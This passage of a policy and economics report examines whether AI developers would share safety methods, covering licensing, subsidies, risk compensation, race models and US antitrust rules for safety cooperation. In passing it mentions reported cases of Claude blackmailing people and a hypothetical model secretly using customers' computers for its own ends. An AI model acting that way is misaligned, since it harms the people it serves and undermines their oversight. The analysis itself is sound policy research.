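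Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is the best example of a safety technique that spread widely. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made models better at responding to users' requests. It is now a standard way to train chatbots. Because developers had a commercial reason to adopt it, we can infer little from its wide use about whether they would adopt a method that mainly protects other people.

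## Would AI developers offer safety methods to rivals, and would the rivals use them?

An AI developer that invents a safety method must decide whether to offer it to its rivals, who must decide whether to use it. These decisions often conflict, because the developer gains most when its rivals adopt methods that would hold them back.

In the two-firm market from the earlier sections, suppose one developer already uses a safety method and offers it to its only rival for free. If the rival adopts it, each firm saves *b* in expected losses from an accident. The table shows how the rival's adoption would change each firm's total:

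| Kind of method | Change for the owner | Change for the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds 3 per unit to running costs | *b* + 5 | *b* − 16 |
| Costs nothing to run and does not affect the product | *b* | *b* |
| Makes customers willing to pay 3 more per unit | *b* − 11 | *b* + 16 |

The owner would give away the method that is expensive to run, since a rival that used it would also lose its cost advantage. But the rival will refuse it unless *b* is above 16. The rival would readily accept the method that improves the product, but the owner won't give that one away unless *b* is above 11. Otherwise, the owner would do better to charge a per-use royalty, as competing owners often do.

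### One company's accident and everyone's reputation

The size of *b* depends partly on how customers react to accidents. If a model can't solve a customer's problem, a competitor can show that its own model can, and the customer switches. Serious safety failures are rare, so a competitor has a much harder time showing that its model would not fail in the same way. A customer who hears that a chatbot has blackmailed someone may decide to avoid AI altogether. If customers react this way, every developer has a reason to want safer rivals, and sharing a method is a cheap way to make them safer.

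This argument is weaker for everyday safety. Users can easily compare how often two models refuse harmless requests, so a method that reduces such refusals attracts customers much as a new capability would. The CT scanner accidents also gave only mixed evidence that one firm's failure hurts its rivals.

AI developers could share safety methods freely and still develop too few of them, because a developer that is happy to share a finished method may not pay to invent one. Suppose a method would cost $30 million to develop and save each of four developers $10 million. The method is worth $40 million to the four together, but none would pay for it alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should strongly suspect such a shortfall in exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and results that spread easily to others. Much safety research makes small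 improvements to established techniques, where the problem is less severe.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem. Many companies may want to take less risk but need to know that others will do the same. They are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other and the shared gain is large.

### Reasons to keep a method private

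A reader of the LessWrong post *On closed door AI safety research* suggests that developers may not want to publish their work on scalable oversight by default, because that work also helps them build better products. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

The post's author and another reader disagreed about whether safety attracts business customers. The reader argued that a business customer bears only a tiny part of the catastrophic risk its supplier creates, and so has little reason to choose a safer one. The author replied that everyday and catastrophic failures are hard to separate. For example, a model that secretly used a customer's computers for its own purposes would cost the customer money as well as being a warning of worse failures. If the author is right, a method that prevents such behaviour is a selling point, and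 its owner has a reason to keep it from rivals.

The post also describes a study of self-driving car companies, which are reluctant to share crash data. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) concluded that one reason was that safety knowledge gives a company a competitive edge. The case suggests that strong public demand for safety can make firms more secretive about their safety knowledge, although crash data is not a safety method.

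Sharing can also hurt a company's reputation. Another reader recalled that when Anthropic published reports of Claude blackmailing people, many news articles vilified Claude, although few other companies were publishing such research. A developer may find it hard to share a fix for a problem without admitting that it had the problem.

AI developers may have reasons besides profit to share safety methods. A prominent Anthropic researcher told the post's author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Delaney and colleagues point out that the founders of all three leading AI companies were partly motivated by a desire to reduce large-scale risks, so these companies may do more safety research than their commercial incentives would suggest. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate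 AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns against relying on such statements of purpose, since the companies are private and have an incentive to beat their competitors.

### A supplier and its competing customers

No published model appears to cover a licence fee that one AI developer charges a rival for a safety method. The closest models concern a supplier and its customers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), one company builds a general-purpose AI model, another adapts it for a particular use, and they share the revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between customers and bargaining over the fee.

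Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice, that damage an agency's reputation or lead to fines. The AI provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then decide how much extra training to do on their own data, and finally they compete as in the Cournot model.

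In a simple version of Tsoy's formula, an agency's cost per unit is

*a* + *h* / (*k* + √*n*),

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *h* measures how expensive mistakes are. The agency collects *k* units of safety data, and the provider has *n*. The agency's own data is more useful to it because it fits the agency's business, which is why only the square root of *n* counts. But the provider's data helps every customer at once.

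The provider can charge by the token, which works like a per-use royalty, or by subscription, which is a fixed fee on top of the bare cost of running the model. Either way, each agency and the provider split the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power, taking the other deals as given.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to ten agencies with fairly similar products. The provider has the same bargaining power as each agency, every unit of data costs 1, and each agency wants a total protection (*k* + √*n*) of 8. The provider starts with one unit of data for free.

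| Arrangement | Provider's data | Data each agency adds | Total spending on data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee per token | 2.7 | 6.4 | 65 |
| Subscription | 6.25 | 5.5 | 60 |
| Best for the industry's profit, given how the agencies respond | 25 | 3 | 54 |

The provider invests too little because it pays for all of its safety training but receives only part of the benefit. With a subscription and equal bargaining power, it gets half of what the training saves its customers. A fee per token gives it even less, because the fee raises an agency's cost per unit and weakens it against its competitors, so the agency loses more than a dollar of profit for each dollar the provider collects. The agencies would be willing to pay together for more training, but they don't do so when each bargains with the provider separately.

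In this example, each agency ends up with the same protection under all three arrangements, because the agencies make up for whatever the provider doesn't do. The provider's low investment wastes money, because ten firms each do work that one could have done for all of them. Low investment reduces safety only in markets where the provider does all the safety training, which can happen when there are many customers, since the provider earns something from each of them.

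Competition between the customers, however, increases their investment in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, though very strict ones could lead firms to stop using AI. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a weak safety rule can reduce safety. In Tsoy's model, how a fixed amount of liability is split between the provider and its customers makes no difference, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees.

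These results apply to lower-impact errors that mostly hurt the firm whose chatbot makes them. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The provider does not compete with its customers, and extra safety data never makes the model less useful, which could otherwise deter them from buying it. Rival AI developers would face all the obstacles absent from this setting. Tsoy's case for subscriptions agrees with the earlier two-firm example, where firms adopted a safety method more readily under a fixed fee than under a royalty, but applying Tsoy's case to licences between rivals is an inference.

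### Cheaper computing and subsidies

A developer may turn down a free method even if it accepts that the method works. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that financial incentives could lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research. Cautious companies have the same incentives, but their leaders' values partly counteract them. If only the cautious companies adopt a method, only they bear its running cost.

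One remedy is to help the cautious companies with money or cheaper computing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines when this works. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning a prize rises with its performance relative to its rivals, and a disaster hurts everyone.

The effect of cheaper computing depends on how much harder safety becomes as systems improve. Suppose a 1% increase in computing spent on safety raises safety by α%, and the same increase spent on performance raises performance by β%. Suppose also that each 1% rise in performance lowers safety by θ%. Jensen and colleagues find that if the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only when θ is below α/β.

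For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each developer doubles its computing for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, the odds of a developer avoiding a disaster rise by about 19%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by about 16%, because the extra safety work doesn't offset the added risk from more powerful systems.

Unless it is large, a subsidy to a single developer can also increase the danger, even if it goes to the more careful one. The less careful rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not do enough extra safety work to compensate. Giving the same subsidy to the less careful developer can be better, because it relieves some of the pressure on that developer, and the careful one is less inclined to reduce safety in response. A large enough subsidy puts its recipient so far ahead that it no longer needs to race and can be very safe.

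The careful developer becomes the better choice if its rival thinks that safety is trivially easy. This holds reliably only when the danger comes from whoever wins the race, and it may not hold if every developer can cause a disaster along the way. It also depends on why the developer is careful. Jensen and colleagues get less favourable results when the careful developer simply expects a disaster to be worse.

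The researchers tested these claims by computer on many sets of numbers but did not prove them. They also assumed a prize of fixed size, so developers care about performance only as a way to beat each other. In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be much better. A free safety method has some of the same advantage as the discount, since a developer cannot use the method itself to improve performance. But the developer can spend the money it saves on performance, and may feel safe enough to take more risks.

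### How safer systems can lead to faster development

When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously, a response called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Similarly, an AI developer with a better safety method could release a more powerful system than it would otherwise dare.

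*Notes on risk compensation*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how this can happen even without competition. A developer chooses how capable to make its system, *C*, after others have set the level of safety, *S*. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is *e* to the power of −*C*/*S*. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative.

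Here is what happens if *k* is 0.5 and safety doubles:

| Case | Safety | Capability | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the improvement | 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| After it, if the developer can build a more capable system | 2 | 1.5 | 47% |
| After it, if the developer cannot | 2 | 0.5 | 78% |

Doubling safety makes a catastrophe more likely here because the developer triples the system's capability. If *k* were zero, the two effects would cancel and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would stay at 37%. These extreme results depend on the formula, which lets the benefits of capability grow without limit. The post doesn't claim that they describe AI.

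The last row of the table shows when a safety improvement has a clear benefit. Trager, Bova and colleagues' (2022) *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore a model in which competing developers choose between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a safety improvement always reduces risk if developers are already at the performance boundary, where increasing performance further would be prohibitively expensive. Below that boundary, competition can cancel out a small improvement entirely, but one large enough to bring developers up to the boundary starts to reduce risk.

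Safety methods may therefore do the most good among developers that care least about safety, because those developers are already going as fast as they can. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly finds that when competing countries are not yet using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will reduce or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

How much this matters today depends on how much developers are holding back. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that they currently show little restraint, so a better safety method could not reduce it much. The author thought this was probably right for now, but expected it to change if developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

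### How much of the gain is lost?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the offset with a model in which three developers compete for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. Each developer chooses how much of its computing to devote to making its AI more capable. In the main scenario they devote 50%, the advance takes 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan took that probability from another group's worked example and does not offer it as a forecast.

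In this model, if safety research produced knowledge 25% faster and developers kept to their old speed, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers respond by spending 61% of their computing on capability research, so the chance falls only to 66%. At the higher rates of safety learning that Gan tested, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain, so better safety research is still clearly worth having.

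*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that it can even encourage developers to slow down. In the paper's model, two firms can change speed at any time, and they risk a shared disaster only when the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle. Suppose firms discount future profits at 10% a year, profits grow by 5% a year when both firms develop at full speed, and the disaster rate is a constant 3% a year while the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

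Racing forever is then worth 12.5 years of current profit to each firm. Keeping pace with safety research is worth 11.1 years if that research advances at a fifth of the firms' full speed, so both would rather race. If it advances at four-fifths, keeping pace is worth 16.7 years. Faster safety research therefore makes cooperation more attractive, because the firms can grow quickly without taking the risk. But each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

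The results differ partly because developers in Gan's model each choose a single research share for the whole period, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. Real developers can change course but cannot always see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that keeping pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while.

### Sharing methods while the race continues

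Even if AI developers share a safety method, each still gains from being first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms favor speed more and the risk rises. Once there are too many firms, they keep racing even though each can expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

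Extra resources always speed up development in this model, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are only a few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms put some of them into safety. The model does not cover shared safety methods, but a method that takes fewer resources to run would also leave firms with more to use elsewhere, so by extension it might do more good in an industry with few developers.

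Gan finds that complete openness about how to make AI more capable would end the race. If every developer published these findings at once, none could get ahead of the others, and each would slow to the pace that is best for all of them together. The period would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about 6%. Sharing only safety methods would not have this effect, because developers could still compete on capability.

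### What people do when they fall behind

These models assume that developers calculate their best response to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. In each round, two players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

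The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

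The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered its odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first choice in the race. The paper's estimates also imply that if a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, being ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

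The experiment is better evidence about imitation than about shared danger, since an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk. If developers behave like these players, a company that visibly adopts or drops a safety method could encourage others to do the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar effect among firms that act strategically, where one firm's credible commitment to move more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too.

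## Which terms would raise voluntary uptake, and who would pay?

For AI developers to adopt a safety method widely without a legal requirement, four conditions must hold. Somebody has to deal with the method's running cost, and small developers have to be able to afford the method. The inventor needs some reward, or there will be fewer methods to share. A firm must not do better by staying out while its rivals adopt. Each of the arrangements below meets some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

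### Paying firms to adopt

The most direct approach is to make the licence free and subsidise the cost of using the method. In the earlier two-firm market, a firm that joins its rival in adopting a method with a running cost of 3 per unit loses 16 in profit. If each adoption saves each firm only 10 in expected accident losses, neither adopts.

A lump sum of just over 6 for each firm would get both to adopt, at a total cost of about 12. A payment of just over 1.1 per unit would do the same for about 7.6. The per-unit payment is cheaper because it narrows the adopter's cost disadvantage, so the adopter loses less business to a rival without the method. Customers also pay less under the per-unit payment, at a price of 17.25 instead of 18.

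Payments per use require someone to measure use, and a firm could claim them for checks that do nothing. A lump sum suits one-off costs, which are a larger share of revenue for small developers. If fitting a screening system to a new model takes $300,000 of engineers' time, that is 3% of annual revenue for a company with $10 million and 0.003% for one with $10 billion.

The method's owner might be willing to pay its rival to adopt it. If the owner already uses the method, the rival's adoption is worth 15 to the owner in this example and costs the rival 6. The owner could license the method for free, pay the rival 7 and still gain 8. But 5 of the owner's 15 comes from facing a weaker competitor. The rival's output would fall from 5 units to 3 and the price would rise from 17 to 18, so a competition authority might reasonably ask whether the owner was paying its rival to produce less.

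Governments could pay through the tax system. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a 25% tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy on managing the risks of more capable models. The credit would expire after ten years.

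Suppose a company raises this spending from $100 million to $120 million. It would receive $5 million if the credit covered only the increase, or $30 million if exceeding the previous year's spending made the full amount eligible. Either way, it would get nothing the next year if it kept spending $120 million. A company with no profits owes little income tax, so the credit would help it only if the government paid out the unused part or let the company use it against later years' taxes.

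The publication rule is the most useful part of the proposal for other developers because so much safety work remains secret. However, the credit mainly pays for research, so it would do little for a firm that already has access to a method and does not want to pay to run it.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, combine a research credit with two measures that would affect adoption more directly. Customers would get tax incentives for buying secure AI products, and the government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. In the two-firm market, a tax break worth 2 per unit to customers would be enough for both firms to adopt. Taking back tax benefits would make not adopting more expensive. Both measures need a product safety test that tax officials can apply, and no such test exists for the rarest and most serious dangers.

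### Buying the method for everyone

In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way for governments to buy patents without having to judge for themselves what an invention is worth. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The owner offers its patent, and the government invites companies to examine the invention and submit sealed bids.
2. The bids reveal what the patent would earn a private owner. Suppose the highest are $24 million and $20 million, and the government goes by the second-highest.
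3. The government multiplies this figure by a fixed markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than their owners can collect. Kremer suggested roughly doubling it, which gives $40 million.
4. The owner accepts or refuses the offer.
5. If the owner accepts, the government holds a lottery. Nine times out of ten it lets everyone use the invention for free. One time in ten it sells the patent to the highest bidder for $20 million.

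The lottery gives companies a reason to bid carefully, since any of them might end up with the patent. The average cost to the government is $38 million. Kremer's best-known precedent is the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, which the French government bought in 1839 and made freely available.

For an ordinary invention, a buyout both pays the inventor and gives everyone free access, which a single licence price often cannot do. Buyouts suit safety methods less well because the auction used to set the payment measures only private value. If a method raises its user's costs and mostly protects other people, nobody may bid for it, and a buyout at twice the auction price would then pay the inventor nothing.

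The auction could also lead the government to pay too much. If bidders expected the government to require the method, they would bid high for the right to charge every other firm for it, much as a table-saw rule would have strengthened SawStop's position. The government would then be paying for market power created by its own rule. Bidders would also have to study the method before the sale, which is risky if the details help attackers.

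A prize avoids the first problem. The government or a charity sets a target and promises a fixed sum to whoever meets it. For safety methods, a good target might be a lower running cost, such as a screening system that stops as many attacks as the best existing one with a tenth of the computing. A buyout doesn't reduce running costs. But whoever offers the prize has to decide how much the result is worth and test that entrants haven't saved computing by weakening the protection. The rules should also require the winner to share the method.

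### When several owners each want a royalty

A developer may want a training technique from one owner, a classifier from another and a testing tool from a third. Even if each royalty is modest, the total can be high.

Ménière and Parlane (2008), in *Decentralized of licensing of complementary patents*, study manufacturers that need a licence to every patent in a technical standard before they can sell anything. Each owner picks the royalty that brings it the most money, and ignores the sales that the other owners lose as a result. The table applies their formula to two manufacturers with a unit cost of 12, in a market where the price equals 24 minus total output:

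| Number of owners | Royalty each charges | Total royalty per unit | Price | Owners' combined income | Each manufacturer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 22 | 18 | 1 |

Everybody, including the owners, is worse off with three owners than with one. The owners could fix this by forming a patent pool that charged 6 for the whole bundle, which would earn each of them 8 instead of 6.

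Each owner would rather stay outside a pool that the others join. If two owners pool their patents and the third does not, the pool and the outsider each charge 4. The outsider earns 10.7, while the pool's two members split the same sum and get 5.3 each, less than they would earn with no pool. Ménière and Parlane note that pools often fail to form for this reason.

Fixed fees also add up across owners. If the products differ enough that a single owner would set a fee that attracted seven licensees, two owners setting fees separately would attract only about two.

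An AI developer, unlike these manufacturers, can usually sell its product without any of the methods. If the total fee were high, it would drop some of them, which would reduce protection. A pool with one low price would help, especially for small developers that cannot afford to negotiate with each owner. But it would not reduce the cost of running the methods, and the Medicines Patent Pool increased licensing far more than it increased product launches.

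Owners can also promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, as standard-setting bodies usually require. An owner that does so cannot refuse a rival or charge it more than others. But the promise does not limit the combined royalties of several owners, since three royalties of 3 might each look reasonable. Identical terms can also burden some firms more than others, as in the dispute over Qualcomm.

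### Licences with duties attached

An owner could ask its licensees to behave safely instead of charging them money. Vendrov and Kozak, in *A Viral License for AI Safety*, base this idea on the GPL, a licence for free software. Anyone may use and change a program under the GPL, but whoever distributes software containing its code must release that software on the same terms, so the obligation passes from one program to the next.

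Vendrov and Kozak suggest doing the same with safety duties. A developer that built on a licensed AI model might have to accept an outside audit, follow a list of good practices or show its own model to an independent reviewer before release. The licence could allow for later versions with new duties, since researchers have probably not yet invented many of the important safety measures.

One reader objected that large companies avoid GPL software and write their own instead. The reply was that the GPL threatens a company's business of selling proprietary software, while most of the proposed safety duties would add little overhead. A clause that let outsiders rewrite the duties later would be harder to accept. Another reader doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms that were both useful and clear enough for a lawyer to apply.

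The choice of technology to attach the duties to probably matters more than their wording. Suppose a licensed model would save a firm 4 per unit and the duties would cost it 3. The firm would still save 1, so it would accept the licence even if it cared nothing about accidents. If the owner attached the same duties to a safety method that saves the firm nothing, the firm would have one more reason to refuse it. These duties therefore belong on useful models and tools. They work only while nobody offers a similar model without them, and they may be hard to enforce on published weights.

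A licence can instead require users to share their improvements. This could be valuable for a screening system, because each user will discover different attacks. But a firm that must share its improvements gains less from making them. The US government made this complaint about the carmakers' free cross-licence.

### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

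The leader's promise to pay a laggard cash for staying out of the race may not be credible. Suppose winning is worth 100, and the laggard could have a 30% chance of winning if it spent 10 on racing. Racing is then worth 20 to the laggard, so the leader offers slightly more than that, in instalments, for staying out. Once the laggard stops racing, it falls further behind. When its chance of winning has dropped to 5%, it would lose money by racing, so the leader can stop paying without prompting it to start again. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the leader instead pays everything in advance, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

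Shared technology keeps the laggard within reach of the leader. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can go back to racing with a reasonable chance of success, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

But when the prize for winning is high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. Intuitively, a laggard that is far behind cannot threaten the leader, and one that is nearly level may prefer to race.

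If a leading developer offered a laggard technology in return for restraint, a safety method with a running cost would be a weak incentive, because the laggard would want compensation for using it. The leader would have to share something that helps the laggard's business, such as a cheaper way to train models. That would make the laggard more capable, which could be dangerous if it later broke the agreement. A third developer outside the agreement could also keep racing, and might gain while the others held back.

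### Rewarding more than the minimum

A safety standard gives firms no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers compete on safety. The regulator sets a minimum safety level and bars any model below it. It then pairs the remaining models at random and rewards the developer of the safer model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or a faster review.

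Suppose reaching the minimum costs $10 million. Under an ordinary standard, a developer whose model is worth $15 million on the market spends $10 million on safety, because anything more is wasted. A developer whose model is worth $9 million does not submit it. With a premium, two developers that had both spent $10 million would each want to spend slightly more to beat the other. The developer with the $9 million model might also take part, if it thought its chance of winning the premium was good enough.

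Bornstein and colleagues call this an all-pay auction because developers bid by spending on safety, and the losers do not get their money back. They prove that, in their model, every participant does best by exceeding the minimum. In their simulations, the scheme raised safety by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a minimum standard alone.

These gains depend on assumptions that hold better for everyday faults than for catastrophes. The regulator must be able to express a model's safety as a single number, developers and the regulator must test on the same kind of data, and more spending must always make a model safer. A developer that could predict the test might train its model to pass it without making the model safer.

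The contest could also discourage sharing, a problem Bornstein and colleagues do not discuss. With only two developers, the one with a better method is sure of the premium if it keeps the method private, but has only an even chance if its rival also uses the method. With ten developers, it would face any particular rival only one time in nine, so helping that rival would reduce its chance of the premium much less. A regulator could avoid the problem by separately rewarding developers whose methods other firms adopt.

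### Who pays under each arrangement

| Arrangement | Lower burden per use? | Affordable for small developers? | Inventor paid? | Can a firm gain by staying out? | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free licence and payments per use | Yes | Yes, if set-up costs are included | Not by the licence | Not if the payments are large enough | Taxpayers or the owner |
| Tax credit for research | No | Only if useful without profits | Partly | Yes | Taxpayers |
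| Patent buyout | No | Free licence, but costs remain | Yes, if companies bid | Yes | Taxpayers |
| Prize for lower running costs | Yes | Yes, if the winner has to share | Yes | Less than before | Taxpayers or donors |
| Patent pool | Only lower royalties | Easier, with one contract | Yes | Yes | Licensees and their customers |
| Licence with safety duties | No | Depends on the duties | Not in money | Yes, if it has a good substitute | Licensees |
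| Technology for restraint | No | Only for those in the bargain | In restraint | Yes, outside the bargain | The leader |
| Regulator's auction | Only for winners | Risky, since losers recover nothing | Only by winning or selling licences | Less than before | Taxpayers and losing developers |

The first and fourth rows complement each other. A prize rewards the inventor and lowers the method's running cost, and payments per use cover the rest, which shrinks as the method gets cheaper. Without any payment, both firms in the two-firm market would adopt a method that adds 3 per unit if each adoption saved each of them more than 16. If the method added only 1% to the unit cost, that threshold would fall to about 0.64.

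### What American antitrust law allows

Some of these arrangements require agreements between competitors, which can be illegal under American antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as price fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

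A developer that gives a method to everyone takes little legal risk. Exchanging methods or testing each other's models would probably come under the rule of reason. An agreement to pause development is harder to defend, because a court could see it as a restriction of output. Felstead raises the same concern about OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. Stafford and Trager's bargain also combines help with restraint, so competing companies that tried it in the United States would face the same question.

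Legal uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only publicly released ones, and Felstead suggests they may have limited the evaluations this way because they feared regulators.

In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidance for companies working with competitors, which included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had issued no replacement by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

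Existing law offers some protection in the meantime. Companies can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance. Under a statute on joint research, courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and limit damages to actual harm rather than triple that amount. The statute does not cover agreements to restrict output.

The largest developers do not appear to agree on how much antitrust protection they need. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow waiver. The two positions may be compatible, because the talks seem to have been about cooperation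 on safety and not a joint slowdown, which carries more legal risk.

### The proposed exemption

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies exchange information and "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff. Their cooperation would have to address dangers listed in the bill, such as foreign theft of models, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first told the Department of Justice about the danger and their planned restrictions.

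A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. The government could still ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the overall danger.

As written, the bill would suit some safety methods much better than others. A developer could give a rival its classifier for blocking help with biological weapons, but a method that reduced everyday mistakes would generally fall outside the listed dangers. A method that also made a product more attractive would be harder to share, because the recipient has to limit its use for other purposes. If the owner charged a profitable royalty, a court might doubt that security was its only aim. The exemption also does not cover exchanges of cost information, so rivals would have to be careful when comparing what a method costs to run, which a possible adopter would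 want to know.

The proposal's prospects depend on the annual defence bill. Claims Journal reported in September, citing an unnamed source, that Congress had added the proposal to that bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year. It could still be dropped from the final text. By early November the House had passed its version, but the Senate had not begun debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Congress had still not settled the final bill in mid-November. If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

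### Would cooperation turn into a cartel?

Critics fear that the leading developers could use safety cooperation to hold back smaller rivals. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can clear it. Its example is Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic formed to find security flaws in important software. Members got exclusive access to a model Anthropic described as far more capable than anything publicly available, so the arrangement could improve security and still put everyone outside it at a disadvantage.

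PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have similar doubts about a waiver. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to the headline of Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). The companies had asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond sharing methods.

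On the other side, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the Banks and Schiff bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists support from Google, but also from AI safety groups and organisations with no obvious interest in protecting the largest developers. One supporter, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, argues that companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" when they can coordinate without legal risk.

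The critics' concern is strongest when the leading companies jointly decide what others may release, or share only within a closed group. It applies much less when an owner offers its method to every developer on the same published terms, with no conditions on prices or release dates. An owner that wants rivals to adopt its method already has good reasons to choose such terms, and could offer them now without an exemption.

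### The White House Accord

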